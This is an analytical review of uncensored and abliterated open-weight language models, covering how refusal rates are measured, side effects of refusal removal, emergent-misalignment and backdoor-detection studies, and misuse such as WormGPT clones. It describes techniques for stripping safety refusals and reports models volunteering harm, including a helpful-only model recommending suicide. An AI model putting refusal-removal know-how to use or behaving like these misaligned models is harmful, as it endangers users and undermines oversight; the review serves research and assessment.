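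Fine-tuned models had a non-refusal rate about ten points higher than abliterated models, but the two groups' harmfulness scores were nearly the same. GPT-4o's scores for them differed by 0.11 points, and Llama 3.3's averaged 4.40 for both. The gap in non-refusals may arise because abliterated models still add disclaimers from their original training to answers that otherwise comply, and a phrase list would count those answers as refusals.

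### The same answers, different rates

Phrase matching can be very simple. Willison (2023) linked to a tutorial that compared an uncensored Llama 2 with GPT-3.5, partly by checking that the answer did not contain the words "AI language model". This check has the same faults as the longer phrase lists described earlier.

The table below shows a model's hypothetical answers to ten harmful requests. The three columns on the right show how many answers count as compliance if the tester uses a phrase list, a judge that accepts partial compliance, or a judge that accepts only full compliance.

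| Kind of answer | Answers | Phrase list | Judge, partial or full | Judge, full only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what was asked | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Does it, but adds a warning with a listed phrase | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Responds vaguely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses in unusual words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses with a listed phrase | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance rate | | 70% | 60% | 50% |

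If a tester excluded the nonsense answers from the total, the judge that accepts partial compliance would give a fourth rate, 67%. All four rates come from the same model and the same set of answers.

Lin and colleagues' method resembles the phrase-list column, where nonsense raises the rate, while Sokhansanj's resembles the next column, where it lowers the rate. This makes little difference to Sokhansanj's results, since leaving out the nonsense and errors would have raised the modified models' average only from 80.0% to about 83%. The choice of method could matter more in a test of badly damaged models, which Lin's method would class as very compliant and Sokhansanj's as very safe.

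Whether a phrase list overstates or understates compliance depends on the list and the models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that theirs reported more harm than GPT-4 did. Lin and colleagues' list seems to have made the opposite error, as their own figures indicate. The list counted 30.71% of the uncensored models' answers as refusals. If all of those had scored 1 for harmfulness and every other answer had scored the maximum of 5, the average would have been

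0.3071 × 1 + 0.6929 × 5 = 3.77

The reported average is 4.24. If it covers all the answers, at least 81% of them must have scored above 1, so GPT-4o must have scored many answers that the list had counted as refusals as at least somewhat harmful. The refusal counts and harm scores differ most for hateful and violent content, where the list counted nearly half the answers as refusals but the average score was 4.47.

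This is unsurprising because the list comes from scripts people wrote to clean training data, where deleting a good example by mistake does little harm. The phrases include "harmful to human beings", which can easily appear in an answer that does what the user asked. So the uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' test probably complied more than 69.29% of the time, and the two studies may agree more closely than their headline figures do.

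A model used as a judge avoids these mistakes, but someone has to check its verdicts. Sokhansanj's check found unusually high agreement. GPT-5 chose the same category as he did for 298 of 300 answers, whereas GPT-4 and the four human raters in Qi and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on exact scores. Sokhansanj labelled the 300 answers alone, so we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed with him. He also doesn't say whether he labelled them before seeing GPT-5's verdicts, which could have influenced his choices in borderline cases.

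Both tests also use few requests. With 50 requests, one answer changes a model's rate by two points. If one treats them as a random sample of possible harmful requests, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a model at 84% may not be more compliant than one at 78%. Averaging over 20 models reduces some of the chance variation but not the effect of the choice of requests, since every model received the same ones.

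Comparisons within the tests rest on even less evidence. For example, Sokhansanj reports that modified DeepSeek models complied with 80% of the requests linked to EU rules but only 50% of the general ones, and suggests that safety training is uneven across countries' rules. However, only two of the 20 models were DeepSeek models. The evidence for a difference between modified and original models is much stronger. Their averages are about 60 points apart, while the standard deviation within each group is about 12, and no plausible counting error would close that gap.

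### Complying and actually helping

In Sokhansanj's preprint, the modified models complied with an average of 74.1% of requests. That figure includes partial compliance, which covers answers too vague to be of much use. If only full compliance counts, the average falls to about 64%. One model complied at least partially with 90% of the requests, but fully with only 73%.

Full compliance doesn't mean the answer is correct, either. A judge looks at whether a detailed answer addresses the request. If someone asks how to open the lock on their garden shed and the model describes in detail a method that wouldn't work, the judge will probably record full compliance. Finding the error would take someone who knows locks or a test of the method, and neither study had experts check the answers. Harmfulness scores don't solve this problem, because an answer can sound dangerous and still be wrong.

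The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models and separately scored how often they refused, gave evasive answers and produced harmful content. With separate scores, a model that neither refuses nor produces anything harmful doesn't have to be classed as either safe or dangerous.

Hobbyists make a similar distinction. They use a public leaderboard on Hugging Face that gives one score for a model's willingness to discuss controversial topics and another for its knowledge of them, as Olga explains in *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer*. The leaderboard's makers keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. A small model with no refusals could score well on willingness and badly on knowledge, and the second score may matter more to someone choosing a model to run at home.

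### Dolphin, Llama and the Venice edition

Neither study reports a refusal rate for Dolphin Mixtral. Sokhansanj's sample includes no Dolphin model and no fine-tune of Mixtral 8x7B, and Lin and colleagues mostly publish averages. The most similar model with a result is a 33-billion-parameter uncensored WizardLM from Hartford's group. In the preprint, it complied at least partly with 84% of the requests and fully with 69%. Hartford made both his WizardLM models and Dolphin by refusal filtering, so a similar result for Dolphin Mixtral would not be surprising, and it would fit users' reports that the model still refused some things. But this is a guess, because the two models have different base models and training data.

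Any compliance rate would also depend on the system prompt, as it did for Mixtral Instruct in tests by Marbut and colleagues. Dolphin's makers expect owners to write their own system prompt, so a single rate for Dolphin would describe a set-up that few owners use.

The modified Llama models in Sokhansanj's sample were among the least compliant. According to the preprint, an abliterated and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B complied with 57% of the requests. An abliterated Code Llama, Meta's model for programming, complied with 47%, and an abliterated Llama 3.1 Nemotron with 35%. The original Llama 3.1 70B complied with 16%.

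Sokhansanj suggests that this may be connected to Meta's strong safety training. But he also found that the original Qwen models refused even more than Llama, while modified Qwen models were among the most compliant in the test. Lermen and colleagues also removed almost all of Llama 2-Chat's refusals by fine-tuning it. The modified Llama models that Sokhansanj picked may simply have been modified less thoroughly.

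Venice.ai, which sells access to the Venice edition of Dolphin, reports a much lower refusal rate for the model, 2.2%. The figure could be right, since the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test fulfilled nearly every request. Its strength as evidence depends partly on the number of requests. One refusal in 45 gives 2.2%, as do 22 in 1,000, but the larger test would be far stronger evidence. It also depends on which requests the company chose and whether it used a system prompt that told the model to comply. In Sokhansanj's preprint, Mistral Small 24B Instruct, the model on which the Venice edition is based, has a compliance rate of 20%. Running the Venice edition on the same 50 requests, with the same judge, would show how much its makers reduced refusals.

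## What changes besides refusal?

Benchmark results from before and after refusal removal do not support a general rule that it makes a model more capable or less capable. Some hobbyists claim that safety training holds a model back, so a model without it is more capable. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) quotes the makers of Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, as writing that "removing the in-built alignment of the datasets boosted performance". Other hobbyists claim that tampering with the weights damages the model.

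### General ability

Young ran three abliteration tools on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One tool searches automatically through many settings, while the other two make a single pass. Scores on the MMLU exam and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, changed by at most 1.6 points. Results on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, varied more.

| Model | Unmodified | Automated search | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
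|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the only gain in the table, 1.5 points for Yi, could easily be chance. Yi's loss of 19 points is far too large to be chance. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. But Yi lost almost nothing with the other two tools, so the way the tool edits the weights must matter too. Young made each edit only once and did not compare the tools at equal levels of refusal removal, so a tool could appear to do less damage only because it removed less refusal.

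Other tests also show small changes with occasional large losses. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports changes between +1.2 and −9.2 points on a shortened GSM8K, with Llama-based models keeping their reasoning better than Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares erasing the refusal direction with erasing a random direction, as a control, in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On 1,000 MMLU questions, neither edit changed any model's score by more than 2.1 points.

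Makers may not notice the damage when it does happen. Abliteration tools commonly check an edit by measuring how much it changes the model's first-token probabilities when answering harmless requests. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that keeping this change small did not guarantee a small loss of ability. That makes sense for a maths problem, where the model can start normally and go wrong several steps later.

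The effects of fine-tuning vary just as much. Lermen and colleagues' run left the MMLU score intact, but Guo and colleagues' heaviest training ruined it. Removing refusals need not reduce ability much, though doing it carelessly can, and the before-and-after tests show no reliable gain. Zephyr's developers may well have seen a gain, but they were choosing training data for a new model, not removing refusals from a finished one.

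### Harmless requests that the model used to refuse

In one sense, a model without refusals can do more. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases describe violent and sexual offences, which can trigger refusals even though the staff are doing ordinary work.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested models on 5,200 requests for translations and summaries in four languages, built from 100 passages in a court's public rulings. Llama 3.3 70B refused about 7% of the requests, while Qwen3 32B refused none. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it added a warning about the content to 26.5% of its translations. A refusal rate doesn't count these warnings, which the court's staff could find distracting or take as an attempt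 to influence their view of a case.

Abliteration reduced Llama's refusals on this test from 6.8% to zero and its warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%. Its translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. Its summaries may have improved. A judge model flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries for omitting or softening explicit details, compared with 3.7% after abliteration. The judges often disagreed on this measure, but when the researchers read some of the summaries, they also found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence.

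The edit also changed behaviour well outside court work. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusals fell from 3.6% to zero. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. The court had a milder option, which was to describe where the model was working in a one-sentence system prompt. In a smaller test, this halved refusals without changing the weights.

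### Accuracy and moral judgement

Abliteration seems to affect whether a model states a fact when asked more than whether it knows the fact. In Wuhrmann and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B lost only 0.7 points on MMLU but 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues had also seen TruthfulQA scores fall. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so the caution that makes a model refuse may also help it avoid popular falsehoods, though this is only a guess.

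*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* reports that after abliteration, Qwen 2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether a described action was wrong, but could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. The format of the question accounted for much of the result, so someone who asked only yes-or-no questions might wrongly conclude that the model had lost any grasp of right and wrong.

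### Tone, and agreement with the user

To find changes unrelated to refusal, a tester needs a task that the original model never refuses. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) uses one in which models repeatedly bet on whether a market would rise. The original Gemma and Qwen models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any difference after abliteration was a side effect.

The abliterated models were more optimistic. Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than before, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also justified their bets at greater length and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at the task. Optimism is the firmest of these results because the researchers had named it in advance as the effect they would test. The changes in wording came from a more exploratory analysis, though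 someone at the Swiss court who tried the abliterated Llama also found it wordier.

A community fine-tune can change tone much more than this, because every example answer has a tone and the maker chooses the examples. Dolphin 2.6, for example, was trained on data meant to teach empathy. In such a model, it is hard to tell which personality changes come from the missing refusals and which come from the rest of the data.

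None of these before-and-after studies tested the expectation that an uncensored model will agree with its user more. Following an instruction is different from endorsing a belief, so a model could write a villain's speech on request and still correct the user's arithmetic. A tester could measure agreement by stating the same false beliefs to the original and uncensored versions of a model and counting how often each one agrees.

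### Political answers

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with two models derived from it. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the first, DeepSeek-R1-70B, by fine-tuning Llama to reason in writing before it answers. The search company Perplexity made the second, R1-1776, by fine-tuning the DeepSeek model further to try to remove its political censorship.

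A fixed set of test questions covers only topics the tester has thought of, so Rager and colleagues had the models name the topics. They supplied the start of an answer listing forbidden topics and let the model continue it. The model then wrote six requests about each new topic, and the topic counted as forbidden if the model declined at least half the time. Forbidden topics became starting points for the next round.

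In a test on Tulu 3 8B, whose public safety data covers 36 topics, the method found 83% of them, only slightly more than the 77% found by simply asking the model for a list. The method helped much more with DeepSeek-R1-70B, where simply asking failed to reveal the political topics.

All three models refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm. DeepSeek-R1-70B also refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic. Llama 3.3 discussed all of these subjects.

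The DeepSeek model therefore acquired its political refusals after Meta had finished training the weights. It probably learned them from the full-size R1, whose answers DeepSeek used to train it, just as WizardLM had learned ChatGPT's refusals. Rager and colleagues' method detects refusals but not their origin, so it can't show whether DeepSeek intended them.

In 96% of the refusals, the model closed its reasoning section without writing anything in it. It also left the section empty before some short harmless answers and some long answers that followed the official Chinese position. When the researchers forced the section to stay empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, so the empty section is mostly a symptom of refusal rather than a cause.

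### How a quantized copy brought the refusals back

Perplexity's fine-tuning seemed to have worked at 16 bits per weight, where R1-1776 answered questions about the political topics, but an 8-bit copy refused 10 groups of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests, while the 8-bit model left its reasoning section empty and said it could not answer.

A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the 16-bit version during development but was serving the quantized one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

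Rounding is a likely explanation, though Rager and colleagues did not test it. Suppose DeepSeek's model has a weight of 0.234, and Perplexity's training lowers it to 0.231. If the quantized format stores weights in steps of 0.01, both become 0.23 and the change disappears. Fine-tuning makes many small changes like this, so rounding can undo some of them and leave the model closer to the one it was fine-tuned from.

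Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this is not typical of quantized models. But quantized copies are very common, and a maker's test of the full-size version may not apply to them.

Political refusals can also disappear without further training. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that erasing a direction for political sensitivity stopped several models from refusing political questions, while erasing unrelated directions had little effect. The GLM, DeepSeek and Phi models kept their factual knowledge. In a Qwen model, however, the direction was entangled with factual knowledge, so the model could answer questions about historical events incorrectly after the erasure.

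### Harm that nobody requested

The changes described so far are modest or confined to certain topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a more alarming change called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

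*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on the 48 they had chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned, so the effect came from the security flaws rather than from fine-tuning on code in general.

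Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score the completions. In a DeepSeek model's completions, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but threatened the other person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. For every model, the researchers measured the difference between the secure and insecure versions so that ordinary degradation from fine-tuning would not count as misalignment.

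GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others, including Llama 3.1 70B, did so in only one. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

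Small models can also become misaligned, because some kinds of data have a stronger effect than insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. It also lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

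The rest of the training data also matters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models on three kinds of bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, at 18%. The paper credits the ordinary conversations with limiting the misalignment, and most hobbyists' data sets contain plenty of them.

### Why narrow training spreads, and how to reverse it

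In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained the model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not.

They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training, and found a feature that responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Malicious or sarcastic characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens those characters and the rest of their behaviour.

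If that is right, it helps explain why the damage is easy to undo. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of examples of good health advice cut it to 0.5%, even though the original problem was with code.

The explanation doesn't yet predict which questions will draw a harmful answer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies across questions. They could partly predict this variation from the model's activity on each question before narrow training, which suggests that fine-tuning builds on tendencies the model already has.

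### Does Dolphin show it?

Testers can't use a compliance rate to distinguish a model that only obeys harmful requests from one that also volunteers harm, because every request in the test asks for something harmful. To find emergent misalignment, they have to ask ordinary questions, and none of these studies did so with a Dolphin model.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI keeps for internal evaluations. OpenAI filtered refusals out of the model's training data, as Hartford did for Dolphin. It then also trained the model to answer every request, which Hartford chose not to do.

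This model had a misalignment score of 7%, but its answers showed no general pattern of malice across the questions. In about half of the failures, a user asked a harmless question about a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide. OpenAI had not intended this behaviour. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human-written data raised the score by up to a factor of three, with mostly the same kinds of failure.

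Leaving out refusals therefore doesn't seem to produce broad emergent misalignment, though one large model trained to answer everything did develop a dangerous habit that a refusal test would have missed. It is unknown whether Dolphin has a similar habit. Dolphin's large share of programming data is not much cause for concern. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before GPT-4o became even mildly misaligned, compared with 25% for bad health advice.

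The models that Lin and colleagues traced to data with harmful content deserve more suspicion, but they aren't an exact comparison either. In most such data, the user asks for something harmful and gets it. The assistant in Betley and colleagues' data is closer to betraying the user than obeying them, because the user asks for working code and the assistant supplies unsafe code without saying so.

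*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training a model to stop refusing requests about a single concept could weaken its alignment in other areas. Further training on data from those areas largely restored that alignment.

### Reading a fine-tune from its weights

Behavioural tests can miss a habit that nobody thought to test for, and makers often don't publish their training data. But anyone can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference to work out what a model has learned. For each matrix, they write it as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

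W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA correction. The number σ is the size of the change, v determines which inputs trigger it, and u is the direction it pushes the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest terms from two matrices in every layer. They record how closely the model's activity lines up with each u during ordinary conversations, then flag any conversation that falls outside that range.

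They tested their method on models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches off refusals, like the one Qi and colleagues built into GPT-3.5. The method flagged 93% to 100% of uses of the phrase the first time it appeared, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. It was less reliable on models that developers had trained to forget a subject, where it detected 36% to 95% of questions about the forgotten material.

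Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the public chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The largest changes pointed to training on mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed some of these in the models' behaviour and found matching examples in OLMo's public training data.

Dolphin's starting models are public too, so someone could examine it in the same way. A merged model would be harder to examine if its maker didn't name the parent models. When Zhong and Raghunathan used only the fine-tuned weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to little better than chance on others.

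*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work showing that comparing a model's activity before and after narrow fine-tuning can also reveal what it has learned. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the feature for dubious characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their test of misaligned behaviour.

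## How many modified models are there, and what are they used for?

Hugging Face hosted over two million models of all kinds in September 2025. Several groups have tried to count those that seldom refuse. Sokhansanj did so before choosing models to test, as did Lin and colleagues. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts originals and copies separately. An NPR report from May 2026, carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, gives a figure for abliterated models.

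| Source | Up to | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | models that probably lack safeguards, including some that nobody modified |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | model pages that match a list of search terms |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | pages that GPT-5 classed as uncensored |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | over 6,000 | abliterated models listed on Hugging Face |

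### Why the counts differ

Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms. Most of the terms, such as "uncensored", suggest that someone has removed refusals. But the list includes "roleplay", which could describe an ordinary chat model trained on fiction. The search also misses any uncensored model whose maker used none of the terms.

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models and traced which other models and data sets each one came from. They then trained a neural network to use this family tree and the models' descriptions to predict which models lack safeguards. They count a model as "uncensored" even if it never had safeguards. The most downloaded model in this category is Mistral 7B, an unmodified base model from Mistral AI, followed by two of the company's own chat models.

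10a Labs gathered 17,727 candidates and used GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant. Besides the originals and compressed copies, it found 547 merged models and 178 data sets. Nobody compared GPT-5's classifications with a person's, so the error rate is unknown. The count starts in January 2024, so it leaves out the uncensored WizardLM models that Hartford published in 2023.

NPR's figure almost certainly includes compressed copies, because it is higher than the number of originals, made by every method, that 10a Labs had counted two months earlier. Lin and colleagues excluded such copies when they counted 548 abliterated models in July 2025.

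The totals are much closer without the compressed copies. Lin and colleagues counted 2,951 models, and 10a Labs counted 4,018 originals and merges eight months later. A reasonable guess is that about four thousand distinct modified models existed in early 2026, but this is rough because one count includes unmodified models and the other omits everything from before 2024.

### Downloads are not users

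The 8,608 models in Sokhansanj's count had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 for which no figure was available. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, had 38.4 million on its own.

Hugging Face counts a download when its servers receive a request for certain files (*Models Download Stats*), and it does not combine repeat downloads by the same user (*Publisher Analytics*). Someone who loads a model onto a newly rented cloud computer every morning can therefore add 30 downloads a month, while a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from Ollama's own catalogue. The number of downloads could thus be higher or lower than the number of users, and the difference will vary from model to model.

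The average number of downloads can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues report 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. But about 73 million of those were for seven of the ten most downloaded models, which Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI released themselves. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

In Sokhansanj's data, the top 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads and the top five received 60.6%. The article's abstract gives 60.6% as the share of the top 5% of accounts, but this must be a mistake. The top 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be about 65 accounts, which can't have received fewer downloads than the top 20.

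### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that made uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them as compressed copies. Only 24% of the makers also repackaged models. The company saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Repackagers use publicly available models, and some take requests from users.

Model-making is spread across many makers, 61% of whom published only one model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies and runs a public request page with about 3,000 discussions. The owner of another says he is on mradermacher's team, so the three accounts may be only two separate operations.

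The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 each, but some makers' models are copied far more often. The account huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them, more than nine per original. Without huihui-ai, the average would be about 1.9.

These copies stay online even if the maker deletes the original. Models also spread to other sites. Lin and colleagues found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five smaller hosting platforms.

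It is harder to tell how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj reports that quantized (compressed) models received only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that most people prefer the full versions. But his figures also show that mradermacher, who specializes in compressed copies, received 21.5% of all downloads. A likely reason is that his analysis of quantization left out about a third of the models because their labels were unclear.

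### The effect of an automated tool

Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, came into wide use in November 2025. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. In the later period, the number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

Heretic probably explains only part of this increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 released each month. The other 155 a month, made in other ways, are still far more than the earlier average of 89. Output just before Heretic appeared was also probably higher than 89, because that average covers nearly two years of growth. However, Heretic's share could be larger than 54%, because 21% of the originals carry no sign of how they were made.

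Heretic seems to have changed which method people prefer. In July 2025, Lin and colleagues counted about three fine-tuned models for every abliterated one. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those made by other methods, according to a US counterterrorism research centre that WXXI News cites. About half of Heretic's users published more than one model, compared with a quarter to a third of the people who used fine-tuning.

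Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the creator of Heretic, gave the Financial Times a larger total of more than 3,500 models with 13 million downloads. The Irish Times published the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. 10a Labs' monthly rates imply only about 800 originals by early March 2026, so Weidmann's count probably includes copies and later models.

### Llama, Mistral and Qwen

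By 10a Labs' count, 57% of the modified models come from Western developers' models and 38% from Chinese ones. Llama makes up 52% of the Western group, or roughly 30% of all modified models. Mistral and Mixtral together make up 15% of the Western group, or roughly 9% of the total. Qwen makes up 80% of the Chinese group, or roughly 30% of the total. The company does not separate Mixtral from Mistral AI's other models.

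Sokhansanj found a much larger share for Llama, at 4,386 of 8,608 models (51%). His data includes models from 2023, when fewer alternatives existed. He also sorted models partly by their architecture label, and other developers sometimes build on Llama's architecture, so some of these models may not be based on Meta's weights.

Both studies show Qwen catching up. Qwen's share of the models in Sokhansanj's data rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. In 10a Labs' data, the share of new uploads based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in spring 2025, and has since been between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks hobbyists choose Qwen because it is popular and easy to get, and found no general preference for Chinese models. Some of the most productive makers still work mainly with Western models.

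People who modify models favour ones that fit on a good home computer. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the modified models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Mixtral has.

### Applications on GitHub

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. About 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and another 16% process documents.

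Dolphin models appear in 499 of the applications, or 30%. The company thinks this is mainly because Ollama's catalogue includes Dolphin, which makes it very easy to add to an application. Some developers may have picked Dolphin for convenience, without caring whether it refuses requests.

An AI model classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, and no person checked its decisions. It put the other 75% in a category for applications that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. None went into a harmless category, so even a program that used Dolphin to summarise invoices would count as ambiguous. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which might include erotic fiction.

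Lin and colleagues found a much lower rate in a smaller set. Two security professionals examined 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, though one imitated Hitler. They found none built for hacking. Their search ended earlier and used different terms, so the gap between 6% and 25% may partly reflect different samples. But the category definitions and lack of human checks behind the 25% figure are good reasons not to treat it as an established rate.

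Neither percentage measures use, because an abandoned project counts as much as a popular one. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the 1,643 applications average about seven stars each, or about 11,600 in total.

About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic appeared, so a shortage of uncensored models had probably not been holding developers back. 10a Labs attributes the rise to improvements to Ollama, but its evidence is mainly that the two happened at about the same time.

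### Web services

Many people use these models through a website without downloading anything. Lin and colleagues found 188 likely services in directories of AI tools, worked out which models 65 of them ran, and confirmed that 52 offered an uncensored model.

Of the 52 services, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 erotic storytelling. Some offered more than one of these. The most common model was MythoMax, a role-play model based on Llama 2, which 18 services used. Six used Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. Erotic services are probably overrepresented, since two of the seven directories list only adult chatbots.

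One of the services, Muah.AI, ran Dolphin models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 under its own names. It had over 14,000 active users, according to its Discord page. Lin and colleagues cite a press report that hacked data from the service contained prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI bans such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users reworded theirs to get round the rules. This is strong evidence of serious misuse on one service, and the researchers could connect the misuse to particular models. It does not show how common such use is elsewhere.

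Large commercial platforms seldom offered uncensored models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025.

### Criminal use

A well-documented criminal product based on Mixtral is a chatbot that its seller named after WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023. CyberScoop reported that Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks investigated two such chatbots advertised on the underground forum BreachForums and found that one ran on Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok. The seller posted the Mixtral version in October 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*.

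The Decoder reported that both products relied on altered system prompts. There is no sign that the seller used a community fine-tune of Mixtral. He may not have needed one, since Mistral had warned that Mixtral would follow whatever instructions it was given. The Grok version used xAI's service, so a seller could build a product like this without an open-weight model.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public record of harm involving AI includes *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), which classes the case as an incident on the grounds that criminals' use of the models had directly led to harm. The explanation draws on a news article about phishing emails and malicious code. An advertisement for a working criminal tool is good evidence that someone hoped to sell it, but weak evidence of how many people bought it or became victims.

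10a Labs describes a developer who published two programs on GitHub, one for hacking and one for generating malware, both running on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. The developer did not train the model further, but used prompts and surrounding software to give the programs their malicious purpose. One had 201 stars and the other 25, so they attracted some interest, but star counts can't be used to tell whether anyone carried out an attack.

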